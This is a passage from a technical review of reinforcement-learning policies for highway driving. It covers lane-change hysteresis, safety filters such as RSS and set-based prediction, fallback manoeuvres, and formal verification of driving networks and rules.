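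Wavering caused by lane-level decisions differs from the oscillation caused by coarse steering. According to *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances* (2019), agents with only five steering values oscillated and failed to stay in their lane, and agents with 9 or 27 values did better. A lane-level policy avoids this problem because its controller can set any wheel angle.

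### Hysteresis and inertia

Engineers usually prevent wavering with hysteresis, which means using different thresholds for starting and abandoning an action. The car could start a lane change only if the faster car is at least 70 metres back, and abandon it only if the gap falls below 35 metres. A one-metre sensor error could then no longer reverse the decision.

The distance between the thresholds has to cover the expected change in the gap during the lane change as well as sensor errors. At a closing speed of 6 m/s, the gap shrinks by 30 metres during a five-second lane change. If the policy applied a single threshold of 66 metres every second, it could start at 68 metres and turn back a second later at 62, although nothing unexpected had happened. MOBIL has a little hysteresis built in, because a lane change in either direction has to bring a benefit of at least 0.1 m/s². The car therefore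 stays in its lane when the two lanes are nearly equal.

Chen and colleagues let the policy learn how strongly to hold on to its last action. Their policy inertia controller mixes the previous action with the ordinary policy:

π(a | s, a_prev) = μ · [a = a_prev] + (1 − μ) · π_core(a | s)

Here π_core is the ordinary policy, the bracket is 1 if a is the previous action and 0 otherwise, and μ is a weight between 0 and 1. If the ordinary policy is equally likely to choose either of two actions, setting μ = 0.8 reduces switching from half of all steps to a tenth.

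A fixed weight would be dangerous, though. If a hazard raised the ordinary policy's probability of switching actions to 100%, the car would still have an 80% chance of repeating its old action at each step. This would delay the switch by four steps on average, or four seconds for a policy that decides once a second. Chen and colleagues therefore train a second network to set μ from the current situation and the previous action. In one overtaking scene, this network suppressed an unnecessary lane change to the right but allowed a necessary one to the left a little later.

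On four highway-env tasks, the method reduced switching substantially, especially compared with soft actor-critic, and earned similar returns. The benefit was greater in denser traffic. Imposing a high minimum on μ reduced switching further but also lowered returns. A simpler remedy, subtracting 0.05 from the reward for each switch, worked on a two-way road but backfired at an intersection. The intersection task rewarded only arrival, so the penalty may have drawn the policy towards a poor solution. The penalty that stopped Hoel and colleagues' truck from driving between lanes may therefore not work equally well in every task.

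### Finishing a lane change or breaking it off

A policy can also commit to a whole manoeuvre. This makes the car easy to predict, but it can prevent the car from reacting to something new.

Suppose the car has been moving left for two seconds when a vehicle ahead in the left lane brakes hard. The car has moved 1.1 metres and is travelling sideways at 1.2 m/s. Even if the controller immediately applies 2 m/s² to the right, the car moves another 0.4 metres left before it starts to return, so a car 1.9 metres wide would extend 0.7 metres into the left lane. Abandoning the lane change in the first second has little effect on other drivers, but halfway through, turning back takes about as long as finishing, and the driver behind may already have reacted.

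De Cooman and Suykens chose strong commitment. Their lane-change options run to completion unless the manoeuvre becomes unsafe or the speed falls below 3 m/s. If an option ends early, the car's next movement can be hard to predict, because the car may stay on the lane marking or steer to the centre of the lane on either side. They suggest a penalty for interrupting a safe manoeuvre, which would act as a form of hysteresis because a new option would have to be better by at least that amount.

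Jin and colleagues' system commits to each decision for a shorter time. The upper policy's guidance lasts at most one second, a fifth of a five-second lane change, and ends early if the estimated risk passes a threshold. This lets the system react sooner, but its decision can also change several times in one manoeuvre. Jin and colleagues report the number of lane changes but not how many the car abandoned, so their results don't show whether this happened.

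The best compromise is probably to commit to a manoeuvre by default and interrupt it only for new information. The system has no reason to turn back if a gap shrinks as predicted, but it may have one if a vehicle brakes suddenly. Telling these cases apart requires a record of what the system predicted when it started the manoeuvre, which a policy that observes only the current traffic doesn't have.

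### Trajectories that jump

Learned planners that output trajectories also have decision boundaries. Many camera-based planners generate several candidate trajectories and follow the one with the highest score, so when two candidates score almost equally, the choice can jump between them from one camera frame to the next. *Don't Shake the Wheel* (Song, Jia et al., 2025) addresses this in a planner with 18 candidates, six for each of the navigation commands left, right and straight. The system finds the candidate closest to the previous plan and combines it with information from earlier plans before computing a new set of trajectories.

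They also introduce a measure called trajectory prediction consistency, which is roughly the distance between successive plans over the period that both cover. In 17 scenes with turns, this distance was about 1.9 metres over six seconds for their system, compared with 2.9 metres for an earlier planner. The collision rate was also 26% lower, so the steadier plans were not less safe in this test. But the scenes are recordings, so the car's plans could not affect the traffic.

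Holding on to old plans can cause errors when the situation changes. *MomADv2* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses an earlier plan only if it followed the same navigation command and belongs to the same continuous drive. It also gives less weight to plans that are older or differ more from the current candidate. Its average collision rate over six seconds was 15.6% lower than the 2025 system's, although another new component, which corrects the trajectory, may explain part of the reduction. On a motorway the command is "straight" most of the time, so checking it would rarely help. The comparison with the current candidate matters more there, because it can reduce the influence of old plans when a new hazard calls for a different path.

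### After a software update

People who share the road with an automated car, or ride in it every day, learn what to expect from it, and an update can make those expectations wrong. Retraining a lane-level policy may move its decision boundaries, so that the car pulls out when a faster car is 55 metres behind it instead of 66. If the controller stays the same, the lane change itself will look the same. Retraining a direct policy can change both the decision and how the car moves.

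Some indirect evidence suggests that successive versions of a network behave differently. *Implicit Affordances* recommends averaging the steering choices of three snapshots from the same training run, for example after 8, 9 and 10 million steps, to obtain finer steering. Averaging can produce a value between the available steering options only when the snapshots disagree, so they must sometimes steer differently in the same situation despite having the same design and training goal.

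Engineers can check an update by running the old and new versions on the same scenes. For a lane-level policy, they can count the decisions that changed and look at each one. For a direct policy, nearly every steering value will differ slightly, so they have to simulate both versions for several seconds and compare where the car ends up.

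## Safety filters that check an action before it is carried out

Retraining a policy can change how the car drives in ways that tests miss. A safety filter, which is separate from the policy, limits the harm by checking each action and blocking or altering unsafe ones before the car carries them out. If a retrained policy chooses to pull out just ahead of a faster car, the filter keeps the car in its lane. To build the filter, engineers need to know how an action would move the car, but not why the network chose it.

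In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) require that a filter never accept an unsafe action, though it may reject safe ones. To count as safe, an action must also leave at least one safe action available afterwards. Otherwise the filter could let the car reach a point where it can no longer avoid a crash.

### The stopping-distance condition

The simplest highway filter checks the gap to the vehicle ahead, much like De Cooman and Suykens's braking test. A car that brakes at b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops, so without any margin the gap d has to satisfy

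d > v_F²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b)

where F marks the following vehicle and L the leading one. With b = 6 m/s², the car behind the truck needs 75 metres to stop and the truck needs 40.3, so the gap must exceed 34.7 metres. Following the two vehicles second by second gives the same answer. Both lose speed at the same rate, so the car keeps closing at 8 m/s for the 3.7 seconds until the truck stands still, which uses up 29.3 metres. The car is then still moving at 8 m/s and needs another 5.3 metres.

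With a reaction time of half a second, the car travels another 15 metres before it brakes, and a safety margin of 5 metres brings the required gap to 54.7 metres. The actual gap of 60 metres is large enough, but if the car holds its speed, the gap becomes too small after 0.7 seconds.

The formula is valid only if the following vehicle brakes no harder than the leading one. Suppose the car behind can brake at 8 m/s² but the truck ahead brakes at only 4 m/s². The car has the shorter stopping distance, so the formula requires no gap. But the car gets 8 metres closer in the two seconds before it becomes slower than the truck, so it would hit the truck if the gap were 5 metres.

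The filter also has to allow for the time between its checks. If it runs only once a second, when a lane-level policy makes a decision, the truck may begin to brake just after a check, and the car will travel up to 30 metres before the next one. At 20 checks a second, the car travels at most 1.5 metres between checks. A filter for a lane-level policy should therefore run more often than the policy.

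### Masking, clipping and replacing

When a policy chooses from a short list of actions, the filter can remove the unsafe ones beforehand, which is called action masking. Suppose a policy would choose "keep lane" with a probability of 50%, "change left" with 40% and "slower" with 10%. If the filter removes "change left", the other two probabilities rise proportionally, to 83% and 17%. A Q-network selects the remaining action with the highest value.

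If the output is a single continuous value, such as a target speed, the filter can clip it to a safe range. If the filter sets aside 20 metres for reaction and margin, the highest speed that satisfies the stopping-distance condition 60 metres behind the truck is 31 m/s. The filter would then lower an output of 33 m/s to 31 m/s and leave an output of 28 m/s unchanged. De Cooman and Suykens's agent with continuous setpoints works this way.

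Steering and acceleration together require projection, in which the filter searches for the safe pair closest to what the policy chose. One common method uses a control barrier function h, which is positive while the car is safe and zero at the limit. The filter accepts only actions that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α · h

so h may shrink, but ever more slowly as it nears zero. In the truck example, h could be the gap minus the required 54.7 metres, which is 5.3. If the truck holds its speed and α is 1 per second, the condition allows accelerations up to −0.5 m/s². A policy that outputs +1 m/s² would therefore brake gently instead. Finding a suitable h is much harder when several vehicles are moving around the car, as Krasowski and colleagues point out. The designer also has to decide how many degrees of steering count as much as 1 m/s² of braking, since this determines which safe pair is closest.

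The filter can also replace an unsafe action with a safe one, such as a prepared braking manoeuvre. Replacement works with every interface and needs only one safe action, whereas masking has to check every action on the list. Masking would require 12 checks per decision for the Ford agent.

A safety filter can check further ahead when the controller outputs a lane change or a trajectory than when it outputs a single pair of steering and acceleration values. Such a pair is rarely dangerous in itself, so the filter has to consider what could happen next, usually by checking whether the car could still brake to safety.

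### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of rules for such filters comes from Mobileye. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, begin by noting that no car can rule out every accident. A car in the middle lane with vehicles on all sides can't stop them from driving into it. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), aims instead to ensure that the automated car never causes an accident. It turns common-sense rules, such as not hitting anyone from behind and not cutting in recklessly, into formulas. For two vehicles travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

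d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)² / (2·b_min) − v_f² / (2·b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r is the speed of the rear vehicle, v_f the speed of the front one and ρ the rear vehicle's response time. The rear vehicle may accelerate at up to a_acc during the response time and then brakes at b_min or harder. The front vehicle brakes at b_max at most.

The table shows what each assumption adds for the car behind the truck, with illustrative values.

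| Assumption | Added distance | Required gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both brake at 6 m/s² at once | | 34.7 m |
| The car responds after 0.5 s | 15.0 m | 49.7 m |
| The car accelerates at 2 m/s² until it responds | 5.3 m | 55.0 m |
| The truck brakes at 8 m/s² instead of 6 | 10.1 m | 65.1 m |

When the gap falls below d_min, RSS classifies the situation as dangerous and prescribes a proper response. The car must keep its acceleration below a_acc during the response time, then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. This provably prevents rear-end collisions, because the response begins when the gap still equals d_min, which is just enough for the worst case. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms the result with a theorem prover for motion along the lane.

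With several vehicles nearby, the car works out its response to each one separately and obeys the strictest limit. This keeps the calculation cheap.

With the values in the table, the truck example is already dangerous at 60 metres. After half a second the car would have to brake at 6 m/s², three times the braking needed to settle behind the truck. This braking would last only about a third of a second, because the required gap shrinks quickly as the car slows. Still, a policy that slowed down earlier would give a smoother ride.

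The same formula can test a lane change, with the faster car as the rear vehicle. If its driver takes one second to respond, the required gap is 101 metres. For the same manoeuvre, MOBIL would have accepted 66 metres and De Cooman and Suykens's test 35, so the gaps required by three reasonable-looking rules differ by a factor of nearly three.

Much of the disagreement is about b_max, the hardest braking assumed for the vehicle ahead. If b_max were infinite, the car would have to treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still, and the gap to the truck would have to be 95 metres. If b_max is too low, the proof no longer holds when a vehicle brakes harder than assumed. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because the values define what a driver may reasonably assume about others.

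### Checking where other vehicles could be

A lane change takes the car through two lanes, and the vehicles around it may brake, accelerate or change lanes in the meantime. Many planners predict the most likely movement of each vehicle. Set-based prediction instead calculates every position that the vehicle could reach. For a car that can brake at 8 m/s² and accelerate at 3, the possible positions of its front bumper after t seconds cover a stretch of

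½ · (8 + 3) · t²

metres, which is 5.5 metres after one second and 22 after two. If the automated car's planned path never overlaps with such an area at the same moment, no movement within the assumed limits can cause a collision.

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Lane Changing Using Set-Based Prediction*, apply this to a policy that chooses among lane-level actions. The filter works as follows:

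1. A planner generates trajectories of up to 2.7 seconds for each action.
2. The filter adds full braking to the end of each trajectory, to test whether the car would still be in a safe position.
3. It calculates the areas that other vehicles could occupy, given their physical limits and traffic rules such as the ban on reversing on a motorway.
4. It removes every action whose trajectories fail the check. If none is left, a cruise control system with its own safety proof takes over.

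The policies were trained and tested on recorded HighD traffic. In each scene, which lasted about 12 seconds, the policy replaced one recorded car and was given that car's starting position and destination. Some policies used a network with memory (LSTM) and others used one without (MLP). Collisions caused by other vehicles were left out, since recorded vehicles can't react.

| Training and testing | Collisions | Reached the destination |
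|---|---|---|
| LSTM without filter | 1.3% | 95.0% |
| MLP without filter | 0.8% | 97.1% |
| LSTM with filter | 0.0% | 87.5% |
| MLP with filter | 0.0% | 75.4% |

The filter eliminated the collisions, but the cars reached their destination less often. Their average speeds were almost the same as those of the human drivers they replaced, but they had trouble changing lanes in dense traffic because the areas that other vehicles could occupy left little room. The human drivers sometimes kept less than the safe distance, which the filtered policies never did.

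Training with the filter took about 16 times as long as training without it. The filtered policies needed one million training steps instead of three million, but each step took 5.46 seconds instead of 0.112.

The filter assumes that a lane change takes two seconds, which for a 3.5-metre lane means a peak sideways acceleration of about 5 m/s². That is too high for a comfortable car, so the assumption would need changing. If the lower-level controller took five seconds instead, the filter would have checked a different movement from the one the car made.

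Safety filters also work with other interfaces. Wang and Althoff, for example, check the trajectory that results from a learned action and keep a fail-safe trajectory ready in case the first one doesn't pass.

### Why masking belongs in the learning update

Training an ordinary Q-network and removing unsafe actions only when the car drives can lead to poor choices. *Deep Constrained Q-learning* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a small example. The agent first chooses between two paths. The lower path is safe and gives a reward of 2. The upper path leads to a second choice, between an unsafe branch with a reward of 3 and a safe one with a reward of 1. An agent trained without the filter takes the upper path to reach the reward of 3, but the filter then blocks the unsafe branch, so the agent gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have had.

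Ordinary Q-learning gives the upper path a value of 3, so the agent takes it. At the second choice, the filter blocks the unsafe branch, and the agent gets 1 when it could have had 2. On a motorway, a policy might drive up close to a truck because it assigns a high value to a late lane change in front of a faster car. The filter then blocks that lane change, and the car has to brake hard and stay behind the truck.

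Constrained Q-learning corrects the values themselves. Its update is

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ], with a′ limited to the safe actions in s′

so the upper path gets a value of 1 and the agent chooses the lower one. In larger versions of this example, the method needed 25% to 90% fewer samples than ordinary Q-learning with an infinite penalty for unsafe states. The saving grew with the number of tempting but unsafe paths.

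Kalweit and colleagues also tested constrained learning in the traffic simulator SUMO, with a policy that chose only the lane. Besides safety, their rules required the car to keep right when it had at least ten seconds of free road, and allowed at most two lane changes in ten seconds. The policy with constrained learning broke none of the rules and drove close to the desired speed. The policy with masking only at the final choice did not change lane in any of its ten training runs. Policies that learned the keep-right and lane-change rules from penalties either drove slowly or often broke them, even after a search over 50 settings for each type of penalty.

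In the lane-changing study by Krasowski and colleagues, however, policies that trained without the filter and had it added only for the test reached their destination without causing a collision in 87% of scenes, as often as the better of the two policies that had trained with it. The reward probably explains much of the difference between the studies. Krasowski's unfiltered policies were penalized for collisions and for driving too close, so they had already learned to avoid most of what the filter blocks. Kalweit's policy was rewarded only for speed and then tested under three rules that had not applied in training. Masking in the update therefore matters most when the reward doesn't already discourage what the filter forbids.

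### A comparison on a pendulum and a drone

Driving experiments rarely compare masking, projection and replacement with one another. In a 2022 benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues compared them on the simpler tasks of balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a simulated drone that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms, some with continuous actions and some with discrete, and trained each combination ten times.

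Every filtered policy stayed safe. Without a filter, the drone's violation rate after training was between 0.94 and 0.96 for the three algorithms with continuous actions (PPO, TD3 and SAC), while a version of PPO that chose from a short list of actions had no violations. This difference is not strong evidence that short lists make a policy safer, because the three continuous policies also earned far less reward than their filtered counterparts and so had mostly failed to learn the task.

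Replacing unsafe actions gave the best results on average. Projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe range, which often leaves little room for the next action. With SAC, projection altered about half of the drone's actions, while replacement with a random safe action altered only 5%. Small rounding errors can also leave the projection without a solution, so it needs a fallback.

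Neither task involves traffic, and both have a safe region that the researchers could calculate beforehand. The ranking may not hold on a motorway, where a random safe action could be an unnecessary lane change.

### Wrong measurements and wrong assumptions

A filter can only check the situation that the perception software reports. If the sensors place a truck at 60 metres when it is 50 metres away, an unsafe action can pass the check. Engineers can add a margin for known measurement errors, but this doesn't help when the software misses a vehicle completely. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) addresses part of this problem by including vehicles that could be hidden from view in its predictions, such as a motorcycle in front of the truck.

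The filter and the policy usually rely on the same perception software, so if that software misses a vehicle, the policy can choose a dangerous action and the filter can approve it.

Assumed braking limits can be wrong too. The safe distance in the lane-changing study assumes that all vehicles can brake at 11.5 m/s² and react within 0.32 seconds. For the car behind the truck, this gives 28 metres. If a wet road limited both vehicles to 5 m/s², the car would need 51 metres, but the filter would still allow gaps barely more than half that long.

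Cautious assumptions avoid this but leave the policy fewer actions to choose from. In dense traffic, other drivers may move into a 65-metre gap, forcing the car to fall back again. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) notes that many existing systems still suit fairly orderly traffic better than dense multi-lane roads and ramps.

Some filters accept a stated amount of risk. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) remove every action whose chance of avoiding a collision is below a threshold, such as 99%. They tested this at a city intersection. The calculation assumes that the car follows the safest known policy after that action, but the learned policy may choose differently. If each of 20 decisions carried the full 1% risk of collision, the chance of avoiding one throughout would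 fall to about 82%.

### Fallback manoeuvres

When no action passes the check, the car needs a fallback, which can be full braking in the lane, a cautious cruise control system or the rest of the last plan that passed. Following the last plan works if every plan ends in a safe stop. The filter has already checked that plan, so the car can follow it to its end and stay safe as long as the assumptions hold. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares three filters that rely on this kind of fallback, including in a highway overtake.

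The fallback limits which actions the policy may take, long before the car needs to use the fallback. If the only fallback is braking in the lane, the filter has to reject any action that would leave the car too little room to brake, even if it could still steer around the obstacle. A more capable fallback lets the filter accept more actions.

Full braking halfway through a lane change would leave the car standing across two lanes. In the lane-changing study, the policy couldn't abort a lane change, so the check before it started had to be correct for the whole movement. Braking also shifts some of the danger to the vehicle behind. RSS makes that vehicle's driver responsible for keeping a safe distance, but a collision can still happen if the driver hasn't kept one.

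### Policies that depend on the filter

A policy trained with a safety filter never experiences the actions the filter prevents. Krasowski and colleagues tested the effect of this by switching the filter off for policies that had trained with it. The cars then collided in 23% of the test scenes with one network and 27% with the other, compared with about 1% for policies trained without the filter. The filtered policies had learned when to change lanes, but not to avoid driving into other vehicles, because the filter had always stopped them.

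If the filter failed on the road, a policy that cannot drive well without it would be far more dangerous than one that can drive reasonably well alone. Engineers can train in simulation without the filter and add it afterwards, which in this study did not reduce safety and reduced performance little or not at all. They can also subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervenes. In the drone benchmark, this penalty reduced the share of actions that the filter replaced from 23% to 10% for continuous PPO with random safe replacements, and the policy also flew better. A rising intervention rate on the road would be an early sign that the policy is getting worse, so the rate is worth monitoring.

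### Does the action interface still matter for safety?

There is good evidence that if a filter blocks every unsafe action, it may not matter whether the policy chooses lanes or steers. The RSS rules apply to any driving system, however it makes its decisions. De Cooman and Suykens's four kinds of policy all drove without a crash when the same braking test checked their actions, and every filtered policy in the drone benchmark was safe, whether its actions were discrete or continuous. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one filter design for four highway-env tasks and changes only the risk measure and the fallback. The robotaxi company Waymo also has a separate validation layer in its cars.

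For collisions that the filter covers, the filter's quality probably matters more than the action interface. But the interface affects how easily engineers can build a sound filter. Checking 12 lane-level actions or one trajectory is manageable if the controller follows them accurately. For raw steering, the filter needs a model of how the car responds to every command and a way to correct commands 20 times a second. If it corrects them often, much of the driving is no longer learned, and the corrections may be as jerky as the commands they replace.

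The interface also matters for hazards that the filter doesn't check, such as debris in the lane.

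## Verification of lane-level and direct control

A safety filter with flawed rules can allow unsafe actions. Engineers can verify the rules, the policy itself, or both. Verification starts with a precise property, such as that the policy for the car behind the truck never picks "change left" when a car closing at 6 m/s in the left lane is less than 101 metres back, the gap that RSS required. Verification covers every gap below 101 metres and every arrangement of the other vehicles, whereas a test checks only a few such situations, for example gaps of 20, 45 and 100 metres in ordinary traffic.

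Validation is the separate task of checking that the property is the right one. The 101-metre figure is based on the assumption that the driver behind responds within a second. If many drivers take longer, a policy can satisfy the property and still cause crashes. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) extends validation to the training data, because the data also specify how a network should behave. If the recordings contain risky lane changes, the network may learn to make them.

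Testing alone can rarely show that a car is safe enough. Ghalan and colleagues cite an estimate that, on roads with one fatal accident per 662 million kilometres, it would take about 6.6 billion kilometres of test driving to show with statistical confidence that an automated car has a lower rate.

### Four things to prove

A proof that the whole car won't cause a collision needs four parts. The table gives an example of each for the car preparing to overtake the truck.

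| Part | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Perception | The list of vehicles includes every car within range, with errors below a stated limit |
| Decision | The policy never picks "change left" when the listed gap is too small |
| Controller | The car reaches the left lane within five seconds and doesn't overshoot |
| Traffic assumptions | The driver behind responds within a second, and nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s² |

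The decision part suits mathematical proof best, because a trained network is a fixed function. Engineers can also prove properties of a classic controller, but only for a model of the car, which may leave out worn tyres or a heavy load. The code that runs in the car can also differ from the controller's equations, so Nenchev, Imrie and colleagues (2025) propose a framework for verifying the code of driving controllers. Engineers cannot prove the traffic assumptions, which are about people, so they can only measure how often those assumptions hold and design the car to detect when they fail.

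In direct control, the decision and the controller become a single part, and perception joins them if the network receives camera images.

### Networks with a few dozen inputs

Most of these methods rely on the structure of common networks, in which each unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z), a function known as ReLU. The unit is either off, with an output of 0, or on, with an output equal to z. For any fixed set of on units, the whole network is a linear formula. A solver can therefore treat each unit's state as a yes-or-no variable and search for the input that produces the worst output.

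With 40 units there are about 10¹² combinations of on and off, and with 240 units about 10⁷². Solvers can rule out most of them in large groups, but computing time can still grow very quickly. A standard criterion for ordinary software testing requires tests that exercise the branches of a program, but Cheng and colleagues point out that this is intractable when every unit is a branch.

In 2017 they applied such a solver to a highway motion predictor with 84 inputs describing the car's own recent speed, the nearest vehicle in each direction and the road. The network output a probability distribution over sideways speeds and forward accelerations. The property to be verified was that the network should never suggest a high leftward speed when there was a vehicle on the left. The table gives the results for networks with four layers.

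| Units per layer | Highest leftward speed with a vehicle on the left | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 60 | Maximum not found, but at most 3 m/s | 3.1 hours for this limit |

All the networks learned from the same data, but some violated the safety property. At a sideways speed of 2.11 m/s, a 1.9-metre-wide car centred in a 3.5-metre lane would cross the marking in about 0.4 seconds. The training data contained no such behaviour, so clean data did not guarantee a safe network. Engineers therefore have to verify each trained network separately, including retrained versions.

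Solvers have improved since 2017, so the computing times are mainly of historical interest.

### Networks that receive images

When the input is a list of vehicles, "a car in the left lane is less than 101 metres back" is a simple inequality on one or two inputs, but nobody can write down which combinations of pixel values in a camera image show such a car. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, add that allowing every possible combination of pixels doesn't help, because the solver then always finds a counterexample that no camera would record on a road, such as an image without any texture.

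One study examined an Audi network that turned camera images into the next point and direction for the car to follow. To express the condition "the road bends to the right", the researchers trained a second network to recognize such bends from the values in one of the Audi network's last layers. They then verified only the layers after that one. They assumed that each internal value would stay within the range found in the training data, which came from a section of the German A9 motorway. A monitor in the car would have to warn whenever a value left its range, because the proof would no longer apply.

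With this method, they proved that the network never suggested steering far to the left when the road bent to the right, but they could not prove that it never suggested going straight in such a bend. The proof also doesn't cover right-hand bends that the second network fails to recognize.

The result for other vehicles is more worrying for highway driving. When trained to recognize vehicles in adjacent lanes, the second network did little better than chance. A likely reason is that the Audi network's last layers keep only the information needed to compute the next point, and most information about neighbouring vehicles has been lost. With this method, engineers could not state the property "never move left when a car is alongside", so they could not prove it either.

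### A control envelope for a single lane

Prebet and colleagues give the most complete example of verifying a network that drives on a highway. They wrote it for the 2025 case study of ABZ, a formal methods conference, where the task was to make a driver in highway-env safe. Their proof covers a straight, one-lane road with one other car.

One verification approach begins with a control envelope, a rule that specifies every acceleration the car may choose in a given situation. A proof about the envelope applies to any controller that stays inside it, whether that controller is hand-written or learned.

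Suppose the car drives behind another vehicle and makes a decision at least every T seconds. It can always brake at b or harder, and the vehicle ahead can brake at up to b_L, which is at least as much as b. If the car doesn't come to a stop before its next decision, it may choose an acceleration a above −b only if

gap > v²/(2b) − v_L²/(2b_L) + (1 + a/b) · (v·T + ½·a·T²)

where v is the car's speed and v_L the speed of the vehicle ahead. The first two terms are the stopping-distance condition from the section on filters. The last term adds the distance that the car covers before its next decision, and the change in its braking distance because it is then driving faster or slower. If the car brakes at b or harder, the last term disappears.

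The table gives the required gaps for the car behind the truck, with one decision per second and with braking and acceleration of 5 m/s².

| Action | Required gap |
|---|---|
| Brake | 41.6 m |
| Hold speed | 71.6 m |
| Accelerate | 106.6 m |

At 60 metres, braking is the only action inside the envelope. If the chosen acceleration violates the condition, a fallback brakes the car instead.

The proof is by induction and starts from a situation in which the car could still stop in time by braking at b. Prebet and colleagues show that if this holds at one decision and the car chooses an action inside the envelope, it also holds at the next decision and at every moment in between. It therefore holds for a trip of any length, whereas a simulation or a step-by-step calculation covers only a limited time.

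The proof holds when the braking force and the time between decisions vary within their limits. It also leaves the speeds, braking limits and T as symbols, so engineers can insert their own values without repeating the proof. KeYmaera X, a program that checks such proofs, took about three minutes to check the whole set.

A second proof covers a car following behind. The fallback is then to accelerate away, and the proof assumes that neither car can exceed the speed limit. The two fallbacks can conflict if the car has a truck close ahead and another car close behind, because one is to brake and the other is to accelerate. The proof doesn't cover that case because it models only one other car.

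### From the envelope to a monitor

The envelope allows many accelerations, and the network picks one. To determine whether that choice is allowed, Prebet and colleagues used ModelPlex to derive a formula from the envelope. The formula takes the current positions and speeds and the network's chosen action, and is true only if the action lies inside the envelope. The derivation is itself a proof, so engineers don't have to translate the rule into a check by hand and risk a mistake.

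This formula, called a monitor, has three uses. A safety filter can use it to replace unsafe actions with the fallback, or to mask them so that the network picks the best remaining action. Engineers can also check before the car drives whether the network could ever fail it:

for every situation x in which the car can still stop in time: monitor(x, network(x)) is true

If this holds, the network is safe without a filter as long as the model's assumptions are true. The formula contains squared speeds, which most programs for verifying networks can't handle, so Prebet and colleagues used their own, NCubeV.

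### Two networks that failed

The case study's original networks used lane-level actions that didn't match its written specification, so Prebet and colleagues trained new networks that directly choose whether to brake, hold speed or accelerate.

They checked the first of these for traffic with two cars. In 3.6 hours, NCubeV found 14,917 regions of counterexamples, meaning sets of situations in which the network picks an action outside the envelope. Such an action doesn't always lead to a crash, because the vehicle ahead may not brake, so the researchers started simulations from situations in these regions. They found 538 crashes when the vehicle ahead drove normally, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when it made an emergency stop.

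One cause was that the other cars in the simulator seldom brake hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to react. During the second network's training, other cars started an emergency stop with a probability of 15% at each decision, and 80% of episodes began in situations where the controlled car could still avoid a crash. The network had only two layers of 16 units, because verification time can grow exponentially with network size.

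The second network had no crashes in 1,000 test drives behind a vehicle that made an emergency stop. NCubeV then checked it for traffic with two to five cars and found 11,059 counterexample regions in 1.9 hours. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 with emergency stops.

These numbers show that a clean test record can be weak evidence of safety. A thousand drives without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of up to 0.3%, and the test drives evidently missed thousands of dangerous situations. The numbers are not crash rates, because the simulations started from situations in which the network was already known to choose badly. They also don't show that the second network was worse than the first, since the two checks covered different numbers of cars.

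The monitor made the first network safe in tests without retraining it. In another 1,000 drives, the vehicle ahead made an emergency stop and the car's own brakes were at their weakest. The network alone crashed in 996 drives. It never crashed with the monitor and the fallback, or when a filter picked the best permitted action. Both methods raised the average reward from 5.4 to 16.5. All these drives began in situations where a crash was still avoidable, as the proof requires.

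The study did not cover lane changes. The proof also assumes that the car measures positions and speeds correctly, so it does not account for perception errors.

### Verified rules for lane-level actions

In *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues used the same ABZ case study but kept the original networks and their lane-level actions. They wrote a few rules that correct the network's choice. One replaces it with "slower" if the gap to the vehicle ahead is below the RSS distance, and another replaces it with "faster" if the gap is much larger than necessary. On a road with three lanes, a third rule moves the car to the right when the right lane is free.

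The case study included 400 drives without the rules and 800 with them. Crashes fell from 210 to 1, but 200 of the 210 involved networks that the designers had deliberately trained to crash. The ordinary networks crashed in 10 of 200 drives without the rules and in none of 400 with them.

The researchers verified the rules with a model checker, a program that examines every state a model can reach. Among other properties, they proved that the output is always "slower" when the gap is below the RSS distance. The proof covers only the rules' output. Since "slower" doesn't guarantee braking in highway-env, the proof doesn't rule out a collision.

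The rules also don't fully cover lane changes. They are inactive while the car is changing lanes, and they treat the right lane as free if no vehicle is ahead in it, even if one is approaching from behind. The only crash with the rules happened on the three-lane road. The software reports only the four nearest vehicles ahead, and the car makes one decision per second, so it detected the vehicle in its own lane too late.

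One of the stricter rules kept the car so far behind the others that it could no longer detect them. The rules then switched off, and the ordinary network slowed the car to a stop. The car covered an average of 80 metres in 100 seconds. "No collisions" is an incomplete specification for a motorway, because a car can satisfy it by stopping, even though other vehicles may then hit it.

### Proofs for lane changes

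In *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres*, Hilscher, Linker and colleagues from the University of Oldenburg and their partners proved that lane changes can be safe with any number of cars on the road. They made the proof manageable by leaving out how the cars move. Each car reserves a stretch of its lane equal to its own length plus its braking distance, and the road is safe if no two reservations overlap.

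To change lanes, a car follows this protocol:

1. It claims an equally long stretch of the next lane, which corresponds to switching on its indicator.
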